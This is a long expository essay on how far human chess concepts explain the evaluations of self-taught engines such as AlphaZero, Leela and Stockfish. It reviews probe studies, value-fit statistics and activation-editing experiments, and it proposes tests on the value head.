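Two perfect players, one with the bonus for material and one without, have the same best moves in every position, so no collection of their games could show which of them receives the bonus. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that this is a general limit on inferring rewards from behaviour, because several reward functions often fit even unlimited data equally well. They also identify every change to a reward that leaves the best behaviour in a task the same, a larger set than Ng and colleagues found.

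Watching a program learn may not reveal whether a concept is part of its objective either. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives a potential-based bonus with one that receives no bonus but starts with the potential built into its first estimates. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of action-selection methods their behaviour is indistinguishable. A chess program given such a bonus for material can therefore behave exactly like one that starts with a guess that material is good.

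The two perfect players have different value functions, which is a good argument for looking inside. In a position that White is certain to win with an extra pawn, the ordinary value is 1 and the value with the bonus is 0.7. A probe for material would not reveal this difference because it could succeed on both networks. Both use material to predict the result, and one also needs it to subtract the bonus. To tell the networks apart, we have to check their outputs in positions where the true result is known.

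Moves can still be evidence against some objectives. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained AlphaZero on nine variants of chess, including one that allows players to capture their own pieces. AlphaZero did so in 52.5% of games, usually giving up a pawn. In about 1% of these captures it removed its own queen, mostly for no reason and in positions it was already winning. That would be odd if its objective were to have a queen, but it makes sense if it estimates the result and gives any two certain wins the same value. This only weakly favours the expected result over the concept sum, because with an overwhelming lead, tanh also brings the concept sum close to 1, with or without the queen.

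### Whether a predictor has an objective

The term "objective" may seem out of place for a value head, which only makes predictions. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimised for from what it optimises. They call something an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because its designer did the searching.

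By this definition, AlphaZero's optimiser is its tree search, and its objective is the value head's output plus exact scores for finished games. Training has optimised the value head to predict accurately, but the value head does not choose between alternatives. The policy head comes closer to choosing because it ranks moves, though it is trained only to match the search. Whether it also compares plans internally depends on how much look-ahead happens inside the network.

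The network alone does not determine what the program pursues. If a programmer reverses a sign so that the search prefers low values for the side to move, the program will try to lose, even though every parameter of the network is the same as before. It may do so clumsily, because the value head learned from games in which both sides tried to win.

Errors in the value head can affect how the program plays. If the value head systematically overrates positions with queens on the board, the search will prefer those positions, and the program will play as if having queens were part of its goal. Exact scores correct this bias only when the search reaches the end of the game. The useful question about a value head is therefore which quantity its output tracks, and in which positions it stops tracking the result.

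### Whether concepts narrow down the objective

A proponent of the shared-concepts view can reply that instrumental concepts are still informative. A network learns them because they help predict the result, so they should partly reflect which results count as good. In losing chess, where players try to lose their pieces, a large lead in material would usually be a disadvantage. Finding that a network's value estimate rises with extra material would therefore rule out losing chess as the game it learned.

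Tomašev and colleagues' variants test how far this reasoning goes. One variant keeps every move the same but changes the objective. Stalemate, where the side to move has no legal move but is not in check, becomes a win for the side that forces it instead of a draw. Other variants keep the objective and change how the pieces move. If concepts identify the objective, changing the stalemate rule should clearly change the concepts.

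The researchers estimated what each piece is worth under each set of rules. They fitted tanh of a weighted sum of the differences in piece counts to the results of 10,000 fast self-play games, then divided each weight by the pawn's weight.

| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| Stalemate is a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
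| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Pawns can also move sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The new objective lowers the rook's value by 15% and the other values by 3% to 6%. Banning castling doesn't change the objective, but it has a similar effect on the knight, bishop and rook. Letting pawns move sideways doesn't change the objective either, but it lowers every value by about 40% or more because pawns become much stronger. It is therefore impossible to tell from these numbers which variant has a different objective.

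The openings don't reveal the rule change either. Tomašev and colleagues measured how far the policy head's preferences over the first twenty half-moves diverge from those in normal chess. The stalemate rule produced the smallest divergence of all the variants, 2.6, compared with 24.2 for sideways pawns. Yet 37.2% of the decisive games under the stalemate rule ended in stalemate. That share overstates the rule's effect, since AlphaZero often chose stalemate when it could also have given checkmate, but AlphaZero was plainly using the new rule.

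The test is limited because piece values are the crudest concepts in chess, and these come from game results, not from the value head. The change of objective is also small in practice. Kramnik, who assessed the games, found that the rule mostly affects certain endgames and that the weaker side can almost always defend without stalemate. A more drastic change would presumably alter the piece values, as losing chess suggests. Still, the comparison supports the third view's main point, that two programs can have different objectives and nearly the same concepts. The difference may be confined to a few endgames, which an average over ordinary positions would hide.

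### Three questions that divide the views

The shared-concepts view is right only if human concepts explain a large share of the value head's output. The view that the best knowledge lies outside human concepts is right only if the unexplained part is more than noise and remains unexplained when more human concepts are added.

A network may not use the concepts that probes find in it. If it does not use king safety, for example, an explanation in terms of king safety does not describe how the network evaluates positions. The same applies to new concepts, such as those that Schut and colleagues extracted.

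What does the network's value estimate track when a concept suggests one result but the true result is another? This question bears most directly on the third view, and a network could do well on the other two questions and still fail this one. Answering it requires positions where the result under perfect play is known, including some where extra material is not enough to win.

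## How much of the evaluation do human concepts explain?

The view that self-taught networks share human concepts requires those concepts to account for most of the value head's output. Several published numbers measure three different things, although they all seem to show how much of the output the concepts account for.

### Probe score, value fit and move agreement

A probe score shows how well a layer's activations predict a concept. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024), for example, uses Stockfish 8 to score 200,000 positions from the Lichess website, then looks for matching directions in the last layer of a Leela network before the two heads. These directions help a language model write chess commentary. But a probe can score highly on a concept that the value head does not use, so its score does not measure how much of the evaluation the concept explains.

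Value fit measures how well a formula made of human concepts predicts the value head's output. Researchers compute the concepts from the board, without looking inside the network. When value fit is expressed as r squared, it is the share of the variation in the network's evaluations that the concepts explain.

Move agreement is how often an evaluation made of concepts gives the same best move as the network's own evaluation. Value fit can be very good even when move agreement is very low. In this invented example, a player has two possible moves in each of three positions, and the values are from that player's point of view.

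| Position | Move | Network's value | Formula's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | A | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Winning | B | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Level | A | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Level | B | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| Losing | A | −0.80 | −0.87 |
| Losing | B | −0.90 | −0.82 |

The formula is never off by more than 0.09, and its r² is 0.99. Yet it ranks B above A in every position, the reverse of the network's ranking. Its r² is high because it separates winning positions from losing ones, whose values differ far more than those of two moves in the same position. Conversely, a formula that always output a tenth of the network's value would pick the same move as the network every time, but its r² would be only 0.19.

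Real chess has the same structure, because most moves leave the same pieces on the board. Material separates won positions from lost ones but is little help in choosing between quiet moves. Klein gives an example in which material is misleading. White wins by capturing a pawn next to the enemy king with a bishop, letting the king take the bishop and then giving check with a knight. Before this sequence, material is level and White has slightly more space, so the usual features give White a small advantage. After the king's capture, White is a bishop down for a pawn, so a formula based on those features would rate the winning idea as a blunder.

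### AlphaZero's value as a weighted sum

McGrath and colleagues fitted a concept sum to AlphaZero's value head:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Here v̂ is the predicted value, and the c's are concepts computed from the board. The tanh is the squeezing function that the value head applies in its last step. The researchers chose the weights that minimise the average absolute error |v̂ − v| over 100,000 positions, and repeated the fit for versions of the network saved throughout training.

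Pálsson and Björnsson report in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* that they used the absolute error because the squared error gave piece weights that were systematically too low. A small example suggests why. Suppose White is a rook ahead in ten positions. The network's value is 0.9 in nine of them and −0.9 in the tenth, where Black has a winning attack. If one prediction must serve for all ten, the median, 0.9, minimises the absolute error, and the mean, 0.72, minimises the squared error. In the formula, those predictions correspond to rook weights of 1.47 and 0.91. The absolute error thus gives a better piece value for typical positions, but it does so by disregarding the exception, and such exceptions are what distinguish an estimate of the result from a sum of concepts.

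In the simplest version of the formula, the concepts are the differences between the two sides in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. McGrath and colleagues divided each weight by the pawn's weight and compared the ratios with the values beginners learn: 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. In results averaged over three training runs, the ratios had come close to these values after 128,000 steps. Nobody had given AlphaZero any piece values, so this is good evidence that the textbook scale reflects the game itself.

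However, the ratios don't show how much of the evaluation is explained by material. Weights of 0.2 for a pawn and 1.8 for a queen have the same ratio as 0.02 and 0.18. But an extra queen in an otherwise level position moves the predicted value from 0 to 0.95 with the larger weights, and only to 0.18 with the smaller ones.

McGrath and colleagues also left out positions in which both sides have the same pieces. This is reasonable when estimating piece values, because such positions carry no information about those values. But the formula gives all these positions the same evaluation, tanh(b), so piece counts explain none of the differences in evaluation among them.

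A richer version uses six Stockfish 8 terms: material, imbalance, king safety, mobility, space and threats. The researchers divided each term by its standard deviation, so each weight shows the effect of a typical change in that term. Before training, no weight differs reliably from zero. The weights for material and space first differ reliably from zero at 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility do so only after 8,000 steps, and they grow substantially from 32,000 steps onwards. The weight for imbalance is tiny at 32,000 steps and soon returns to about zero.

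The near-zero weight for imbalance agrees with the probes, which cannot recover that term from AlphaZero's last layers. But that weight means only that imbalance adds little to the other five terms. Material and imbalance both depend on which pieces are on the board, so material may account for some of what imbalance would otherwise contribute. In one of their regressions on Stockfish's network, Pálsson and Björnsson avoided this overlap by replacing both terms with piece counts and simple yes-or-no patterns. Having both bishops, which the imbalance term rewards, then raised the network's evaluation. So did control of an open file (a column without pawns), connected rooks and doubled pawns for the opponent.

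These weights don't measure how well the formula fits AlphaZero's evaluation, and neither the 2021 preprint by McGrath and colleagues nor the main text of the 2022 journal version gives an r² or an average error for that fit. The r² of more than 0.75 from the same work is for a probe that predicts Stockfish's total score from AlphaZero's activations. It doesn't measure the share of AlphaZero's evaluation that human concepts explain, which remains unknown.

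### A fit below one half in Stockfish

Pálsson and Björnsson report the closest published figure, an r² below one half for predicting the evaluation of Stockfish 14.1's network from the engine's thirteen hand-written terms, though this conflicts with their own table of shares. The figure is somewhat relevant to Leela because the Stockfish team, in announcing version 14, named its collaboration with the Leela developers as one of two advances that made the evaluation more accurate.

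This r² also depends on the scale. Pálsson and Björnsson fitted the network's raw score, not the expected result. If the network's score is +12 and the formula's is +8, the error is four pawns, even though White is winning easily in both cases. For example, if tanh(s/4) is used to convert a score s to an expected result, +8 and +12 differ by only 0.03, while a level position and +1 differ by 0.24. A fit on that scale would give less weight to lopsided positions, and its r² could be quite different.

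According to the Stockfish team's release note for version 15.1, a score of +1 now means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, rather than an advantage of one pawn.

The r² of a plain weighted sum is a minimum for what human concepts can explain. The regression can change the thirteen weights, but it can't change what goes into each term or let one term modify another. A player might judge that an extra pawn matters less when the remaining pieces make the endgame hard to win. A sum with fixed weights can include that judgement only if someone has written it into one of the terms, as Stockfish's programmers did with their "winnable" term. So even if an r² of one half were reliable, human concepts might still explain some of the other half.

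### What the largest errors have in common

Two formulas with the same r² can make very different kinds of errors. If a formula is missing a concept, that concept may appear in many of the positions with the largest errors, whereas those positions should have nothing in particular in common if the errors are noise.

McGrath and colleagues fitted a probe to predict Stockfish 8's total score, and its errors show a pattern. In 12 of the roughly 15 test positions where the prediction was furthest from Stockfish's score, White could take Black's queen and the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did.

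They attribute the pattern to AlphaZero's search, which, unlike Stockfish's, may stop halfway through an exchange. AlphaZero's network therefore has to anticipate the recapture, and the probe picks up some of that anticipation.

These residuals arise because the label ignores pending captures, which players take into account. Even beginners know that a queen about to be captured is worth little. The residuals are therefore clearly not noise, and they don't point to a concept humans lack. A researcher could correct the label by playing out pending captures before computing the score, then measure how much the fit improves.

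Selecting the 15 largest errors exaggerates the importance of queens, though. Miscounting a queen causes an error of about nine pawns and miscounting a rook about five, which become 81 and 25 when squared. Pending rook captures could be common and still never appear among the 15, and a misjudged pawn structure worth half a pawn has no chance of appearing. Finding what makes up most of the unexplained variation would also require examining errors of ordinary size.

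Examining the residuals of the formula for v would be even more informative, because those belong to AlphaZero's evaluation and not to a probe. The closest equivalent is the set of positions where Pálsson and Björnsson saw Stockfish's network and formula disagree. Those positions contain forks, mating attacks and promoting pawns, which are also familiar to players.

### Stockfish before and after its neural network

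Matches between engines test a concept-based evaluation by the quality of the moves it leads to. When the Stockfish team added a neural network in August 2020, the program could run the same search with either its concept-based evaluation or the network. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports that over 60,000 fast games on one processor thread, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a lead of 93 Elo points. In 40,000 somewhat longer games on eight threads, it led by 89 Elo points. A lead of about 90 Elo points means scoring roughly 63% of the available game points.

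The gap between the hand-written evaluation and the network soon widened. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, puts that release about 130 Elo points above version 11, though this gain includes the effect of every other change between the two versions. By the time the team deleted the hand-written evaluation from the code in August 2023, it was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to Stockfish documentation reproduced in *SF wiki exploration*, a Lichess forum post. With a 250-point advantage, the stronger side would be expected to score about 81%.

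The deleted classical evaluation made up roughly a quarter of Stockfish's code. In their message about the change, reproduced in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*, the developers call it probably the best evaluation of its class but unimportant for the engine's strength. They had kept it for five releases, partly in the hope that it would supply useful inputs to the network or the search, but it didn't. By the end, Stockfish used it only for positions that a large material difference had nearly decided, where a simple count is usually enough. Version 16.1, the first release without it, has a second neural network for easily decided positions. The Stockfish team measured a total gain of up to 27 points for that release, so removing the classical evaluation evidently didn't seriously weaken the engine.

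The first 90 points of these gains probably came from look-ahead rather than from knowledge that human concepts leave out. The network of August 2020 learned from searches that used the hand-written formula, so its training targets contained human concepts and look-ahead, but no other source of chess knowledge. The network could beat the formula by learning to predict in one step the evaluation that the formula gave only after several moves of search. This fits the queen captures in AlphaZero, where the difference also came from look-ahead.

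The argument doesn't extend to the full 250 points, because later networks also learned from Leela's data. The figure is also a flawed measure of missing concepts. The developers kept working on the network after they had stopped improving the hand-written formula. Search also corrects many evaluation errors, so two evaluations that often disagree about a position can still lead to the same move. Elo points show that the network's judgements are more useful for winning games, but they can't be converted into the share of the evaluation that concepts explain.

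Human concepts can still be useful to a strong engine, despite the failure of the old code. The Stockfish team later improved its network by giving it threatened pieces and pairs of pawns as inputs.

### The same bishop worth 4.5 or 9.5 pawns

The familiar piece values date back to the 18th century, and players have long known that they are averages. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman's modern scale, for instance, has different values for positions with and without queens. Similarly, Pálsson and Björnsson found that in both of Stockfish's evaluations, the other pieces lose value relative to pawns as the game progresses.

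Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, studied how much a piece's worth depends on the whole position. They define the worth of a piece x as the change in the evaluation when it disappears from the board:

worth of x = E(position) − E(position without x)

E is Stockfish 17's evaluation after a search to depth 20. The researchers calculated about 12 million of these values from the games of former world champion Magnus Carlsen, and another 12 million from slow games between grandmasters in 2023. They then trained small neural networks to predict the values in games left out of the training.

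Some of the networks received only the type, colour and square of the piece. Others also received a compressed description of the whole board.

| Games | Average error without the board | Average error with the board |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsen's games | 0.83 pawns | 0.73 pawns |
| Grandmaster games from 2023 | 0.78 pawns | 0.65 pawns |

Adding another layer to the networks that weren't given the board changed their error by less than 0.01 pawns, so they were limited more by missing information than by size. For example, the best network with the board values a Black bishop on g7 at 4.5 pawns in a position where a chain of White pawns restricts it, and at 9.5 in another where it takes part in an attack along an open diagonal. A network without the board has to give the same value in both positions, 5.4.

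The reduction in error, 13% for Carlsen's games and 16% for the others, probably understates how much the position matters. On the 2023 games, the network given the board had an average error of 0.53 pawns in training and 0.65 on new games, so it had partly memorised its examples. A better model could probably use the board more effectively. The target also includes tactics, because Stockfish searches before it evaluates, so a piece that the opponent is about to capture is worth little, however well placed it looks. The figures therefore describe how a piece's worth varies in chess, not how any network's value head reaches its estimate.

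The definition also shows why adding up separate contributions can fail. Suppose an attack is worth six pawns and needs both a queen and a knight. Removing either piece ends the attack, so each gets credit for all six pawns, and a sum over pieces counts the attack twice. To avoid this, a formula needs a term for the combination. This is an argument against fixed weights for separate pieces, but the combination is still a human concept: "the queen and knight are attacking together."

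### A value fit for Leela

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have fitted Leela's value output to a list of human concepts, although the network is public. Recent studies address related questions. Lin and colleagues sorted the features they found in Leela into groups, including one they call value features, and asked three chess players to rate features from 1 to 5 for consistency and complexity. Monroe and colleagues report features that correspond to forks and pins, along with lesser-known patterns. Sandmann and colleagues use Stockfish 8's terms to describe how the preferred moves change from layer to layer. Even if a network contains thousands of recognisable features, much of its evaluation could depend on other features.

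To settle the question, researchers would fix a list of concepts in advance, fit a formula that predicts the network's value from them, and test it on positions from games not used in the fit. They would play out pending captures before computing the concepts, so that a half-finished queen exchange does not distort the result. They would then report r² for piece counts alone, for the Stockfish terms, for a longer list of patterns, and for formulas in which one concept can change the effect of another. Positions with level material need a separate figure, because piece counts can't help there.

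How well a second strong network, trained separately, predicts Leela's value would be a fairer ceiling for this test than an r² of 1. Separately trained networks disagree, and no list of concepts should have to reproduce the quirks of one training run. The formula's size also matters, because with enough patterns and enough freedom to combine them, it could reconstruct the whole board and imitate the network without explaining anything to a human reader. A short formula that comes close to the ceiling would strongly support the shared-concepts view.

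If the fit levels off well below the ceiling, the unexplained part could be knowledge or error. The results of games can distinguish the two. Let Leela play many games from the test positions, record each result z, and fit one more number, β:

z = v̂ + β(v − v̂) + chance

Here v is Leela's value, v̂ is the formula's value, and β is the coefficient on the difference v − v̂ when predicting game results. β will be 1 if Leela's value is an accurate expected result, and 0 if the difference is only noise. If β stays near 1 as researchers add more human concepts to the formula, that would be the best evidence so far that a network's evaluation uses knowledge we don't have concepts for.

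The invented table shows why move agreement needs its own test. Monroe and colleagues' largest network reached a rating of 2466 when it chose moves by looking one move ahead. Researchers could repeat this test with the concept formula in place of the value head and measure the rating again. The drop in rating would show how much of the network's ability to choose moves the formula fails to reproduce. When the formula and the value head choose different moves, researchers should also record how much value the formula's move gives up, because the two moves may be equally good.

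## Does the network use the concepts that probes find?

AlphaZero and Leela have one main network that feeds a policy head, which suggests moves, and a value head, which predicts the result. A concept stored in the main network may affect either head, both or neither. Suppose a layer holds only two numbers, a for the expected result and b for king safety, and the value head computes tanh(a). A probe can read king safety perfectly from b, but changing b doesn't change the value.

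Networks contain concepts that they don't always use when choosing moves. Jiao and colleagues studied this in Maia-2, which predicts human moves at a chosen rating. They collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating setting but finds the best move at higher ones. Their probes detected the 172 concepts about equally well at every setting. But at the settings where Maia-2 still chose wrongly, 93.7% of its moves failed to deal with the relevant concept, for instance by neither moving nor defending an attacked piece. That figure is high partly because the researchers selected positions with blunders. The probe scores may be steady because the concepts are already readable after Maia-2's initial processing of the board, which the rating doesn't affect.

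Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, to test whether the activations contained enough information for better moves. Best-move accuracy at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. A layer retrained for one concept did not help much with others, and above the lowest ratings it was on average worse than the original. The activations therefore contained the information, but at low rating settings the original network mostly did not use it.

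### What can go wrong with an intervention

Testing whether a network uses a concept requires changing that concept, which is hard to do on the board without changing something else. In McGrath and colleagues' example of a pinned queen, even removing the attacking piece would change the material balance.

Editing the activations isn't limited by the rules of chess, but Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common edits often produce activations unlike any that the network produces itself. In their simplest example, two activations form a point that always stays within a circle of radius 1. If a researcher combines the first number from (1, 0) with the second from (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle, even though both numbers came from real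 inputs.

Such a departure can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the edit adds a vector d with Wd = 0, the layer's output stays the same. Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. The output may then change as the researcher predicted, but for a reason unrelated to how the network normally works. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that this is hard to detect because nobody knows beforehand which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

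One partial remedy is to intervene in several ways. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a chess-playing model that reasons in activations instead of words, compares six conditions, ranging from no change to severe corruption. One condition replaces activations with zeros, which never happens in training or normal use, so an effect that appears only in that condition could be a reaction to the strange input.

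### Amplifying concepts in AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues tested whether their concept vectors influence AlphaZero's moves. They used the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of chess puzzles sorted by theme, such as knight outposts or open files, with 100 positions per theme. For each theme they found a vector v by their usual method, comparing the lines that AlphaZero's search chose with worse ones. They then pushed a layer's activations z towards it:

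z̃ = (1 − α) z + αβ (‖z‖ / ‖v‖) v

Here ‖z‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original activations to replace, and β sets the strength of the concept relative to those activations. The researchers intervened at layers 18 and 19, which are at the end of the main network, and at layer 23, which is in the policy head. They counted how often the policy head's top-ranked move was one of the puzzle's accepted solutions.

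Amplifying a concept could raise this number, and the gain was largest for the vectors that had best separated good lines from bad ones on test data. This link is the most useful part of the result, because we would have no reason to expect better vectors to help more if they were unrelated to the policy head's choices.

At the researchers' preferred setting of β = 0.01, and with α = 0.5, the formula halves all the original activations and adds a concept vector only 1% as long as what remains. Halving the activations can by itself change the network's top move, because later layers also add fixed numbers that don't shrink. The comparison between good and poor vectors partly controls for this, since both undergo the same halving. But the two groups contain different themes, and some themes may be more sensitive to halving. Amplifying a random vector of the same length would be a cleaner control.

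In a tuning run on two themes at layer 23, stronger pushes lowered the score, from 59.4 with β = 0.01 to 47.8 with β = 1 and 40.3 with β = 2. This drop is consistent with large edits taking the network into unfamiliar states, but too much emphasis on a single concept could also produce bad moves.

It's also unclear how specific the vectors are, since any of them might partly track AlphaZero's estimate of the result. Researchers could check this by amplifying the open-file vector while AlphaZero solves puzzles about knight outposts. If the gain is as large as it is on open-file puzzles, the vector isn't specific to its theme.

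### Deleting a piece from a language model's board

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, made more precise edits in a very different network. He trained small language models only to predict the next character in the text of 16 million human games. The models never receive a board, so they must infer the pieces' positions from the moves. Linear probes could read the contents of each square with up to 99.6% accuracy.

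Karvonen then used the probes to edit this internal board. In each of 5,000 positions, he picked a piece that the model was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations. He left the text of the game unchanged. If the model uses its internal board, it should now play as if the pawn were gone.

| Model | Moves legal without the piece, before the edit | After the edit |
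|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 41.0% | 90.4% |
| 16 layers | 40.5% | 92.0% |

The rate before the edit was low because the unedited model often moved the piece that was supposed to be missing. After the edit, the model sometimes moved another piece onto the "empty" square, which is illegal on the real board but is further evidence that it treated the piece as gone. The edit also made the other pawns less distinct in the model's internal board. Success depended heavily on which layer was edited. In the 8-layer model, editing only the fifth layer succeeded 85.5% of the time, while editing only the first succeeded 7.7% of the time.

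The same models estimate how strong the players are, which helps predict their next moves. Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games between strong players, did the same for weak players, and took the difference as a "skill" direction. Subtracting it from the 16-layer model's activations cut its score against the weakest level of Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%. Adding it helped little in normal games, but in games that began with twenty random moves, it raised the score from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that random openings look like beginners' play, so the model continues in the same style. Consistent with this, a probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill.

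These experiments are good evidence that a network can use what a linear probe finds, and that an edit can change one fact while leaving most others alone. They show much less about value networks trained by self-play. AlphaZero receives the board as input, so it would be unsurprising if a probe could detect a pawn on c2. It also trains only against itself, so estimating its opponent's rating would not help it. Karvonen's models have no value head, so he measured move legality and game results.

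### A missed mate in Leela

Lin and colleagues traced individual moves through the network of Leela, which learned by self-play. They used simplified replacements for both kinds of component in each of Leela's 15 layers, those that transfer information between squares and those that process each square separately. Each replacement has 16,384 features, but only 30 are active on a given square. The replacements are approximate, and some account for little more than 60% of the variation in the original component's output.

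To measure what a feature does, the researchers change its contribution to the activations h:

h̃ = h + α a W

Here a is the feature's activation on a square, and W is the direction the feature adds to the network. Setting α = −1 removes the feature's contribution. The effect on a move is its probability after the change minus its probability before. Lin and colleagues also measure how removing one feature changes others in later layers, and link the most influential features into a diagram of how the network arrives at a move.

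One feature in the final layer tends to be active on every square when Leela's predicted value is above 0.8, and another when it is below −0.8. The first has 89.9% precision and 41.6% recall, and the second 83.1% and 77.7%. These scores show that the features accompany extreme values, as one might expect so close to the output, but not whether they cause those values or which earlier concepts activate them.

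The most detailed example is a position in which White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. Leela's policy head gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7. Such failures are rare. In a separate test, the network found the right move in 99.6% of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles.

The mate works because White's bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7. Lin and colleagues found three features, in different layers, that carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Blocking this transfer in all three lowered the probability of the mate from 28.8% to 23.4%. Subtracting double the features' contributions lowered it to 0.7%. The stronger intervention is harder to interpret, because it reverses the contributions instead of removing them and may create a state the network never reaches. Lin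 and colleagues justify it by noting that several layers carry nearly the same information, so removing one copy has little effect.

Black's rook on f7 would defend h7 if a knight on g7 weren't in the way. One feature marks the squares that an enemy rook defends along its row, and in this position it is active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended that square, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3%, and several later features for queen attacks on h7 switched off. This is good evidence that Leela uses the feature to judge whether the capture is safe, since a rook defending h7 could recapture.

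White's own pawn on g2 has nothing to do with the mate, yet it is the main reason Leela hesitates.

| Move | Original position | Pawn removed from the board | Pawn feature removed inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Here, editing the board and editing the activations have almost the same effect. Because the edited board is an ordinary input, the effect of editing the activations is unlikely to come from an unnatural state inside the network.

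The reason the pawn matters is less certain. Lin and colleagues propose that it makes Leela evaluate its queen as protected and its defence as stable, which biases it towards cautious moves. As evidence, they show that removing the pawn feature weakens a later feature for queen exchanges by 37%. But when they suppressed that later feature at twice the strength needed to remove it, the probability of the mate rose by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 62 when they removed the pawn feature. Most of the pawn feature's effect must therefore occur without passing through the queen-exchange feature, and caution is a plausible explanation for only a small part of it.

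### Deeper layers at higher skill

A network may also use different parts of itself for the same concept under different conditions. Litman studied Maia-3, a successor of Maia-2 with eight layers of sixteen attention heads each. Attention heads move information between squares and are unrelated to the policy and value heads. He removed the attention heads one at a time, at every rating setting from 700 to 2500, and recorded the change in the logit of a chosen move. The logit is the score that the network converts into a probability.

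He summarised the results as the average depth of the heads that matter, weighted by the size of their effects:

depth = Σ (layer × |change in score|) / Σ |change in score|

If heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 3 and heads in layer 6 a total effect of 1, the depth is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4 = 3. If the effect in layer 6 then grows to 3, the depth becomes 4, although the effect in layer 2 has not changed.

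Something similar happened with forks, moves that attack the king and queen together. For each piece, the average depth rose at all eighteen steps between the lowest and highest settings. The total increase was 0.88 layers for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount throughout. Two deeper heads became four to eight times more influential on knight forks, and at the highest setting they accounted for 30% of the total effect. One of these two heads connects valuable pieces with squares from which a knight could fork them.

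To test whether the increase in depth only reflects greater confidence in good moves at higher rating settings, Litman looked at moves that hang a piece, which become less likely as the rating rises. Their depth still increased, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers. He also compared each knight fork with edited versions of the position in which the knight only gave check or only attacked the queen. The increase was 0.86 layers for the fork, 0.40 for the check alone and 0.34 for the attack on the queen alone. Litman considers this consistent with a fork being more than the sum of its parts, but the evidence is weak because separate changes in an average don't normally sum to the combined change.

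The study shows that researchers cannot assume a concept's place in the network is fixed. It is weaker evidence on whether Maia-3 uses the concept of a fork, because removing a head also removes everything else the head does.

### Moves and values

| Study | Network | Change | Output measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schut and colleagues | AlphaZero (self-play) | Concept vectors amplified | Preferred move in puzzles |
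| Karvonen | Language models (human games) | Piece deleted, skill raised or lowered | Legality of moves, game results |
| Jiao and colleagues | Maia-2 (human games) | Final layer retrained, features amplified | Preferred move |
| Lin and colleagues | Leela (self-play) | Features removed or copied | Move probabilities, later features |
| Litman | Maia-3 (human games) | Attention heads removed | Score of one move |

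None of these experiments reports how the value head responds, and neither does Du's patching of ladders in Leela Zero or the patching of future moves in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Sandmann and colleagues steered Leela against safety concepts and scored the result by the puzzles it solved. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* does report evaluations, which change dramatically in some positions when a single stone changes colour. But changing a stone edits the board, so it doesn't show which activations were responsible.

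Evidence about a network's move choices is a poor substitute for evidence about its value head. An exposed king might lower the value of every available move by the same amount, in which case the value head would depend heavily on king safety but the preferred move would stay the same. Conversely, the policy head might use a concept to choose between two moves of equal value.

Recording how an edit changes the value would often have taken little extra work. An edit at AlphaZero's layer 18 or 19 changes the input to both the policy and value heads, so the network computed a new value that could have been recorded. Maia-3 also estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss each time it processes a position. Schut and colleagues found vectors for human concepts inside AlphaZero's value head. In the head's first layer, vectors for the Stockfish concepts ranked test positions correctly 75% of the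 time, about as well as at layer 19 and above the 50% expected by chance. The concepts can therefore be read from the part of the network that computes the value, but that alone doesn't show that they influence it.

### A test on the value head

A decisive test would start with pairs of real positions, A and B, that differ in one concept and as little else as possible. Let u be the direction of that concept in some layer, scaled to length 1. The edit gives position A the amount of the concept found in B, and leaves the rest of A's activations alone:

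z′ = z_A + (u·z_B − u·z_A) u

The value head then produces a new value v′, and the share of the difference that the concept direction carries is

share = (v′ − v_A) / (v_B − v_A)

If the values of A and B are 0.1 and 0.5, and the edit raises A's value to 0.4, the share is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. Taking the size of the edit from a real position avoids an arbitrary strength, but the resulting combination of activations could still be unnatural. The researchers would therefore need to repeat the test with random directions and directions for unrelated concepts. They should also use probes to check that other concepts stayed the same.

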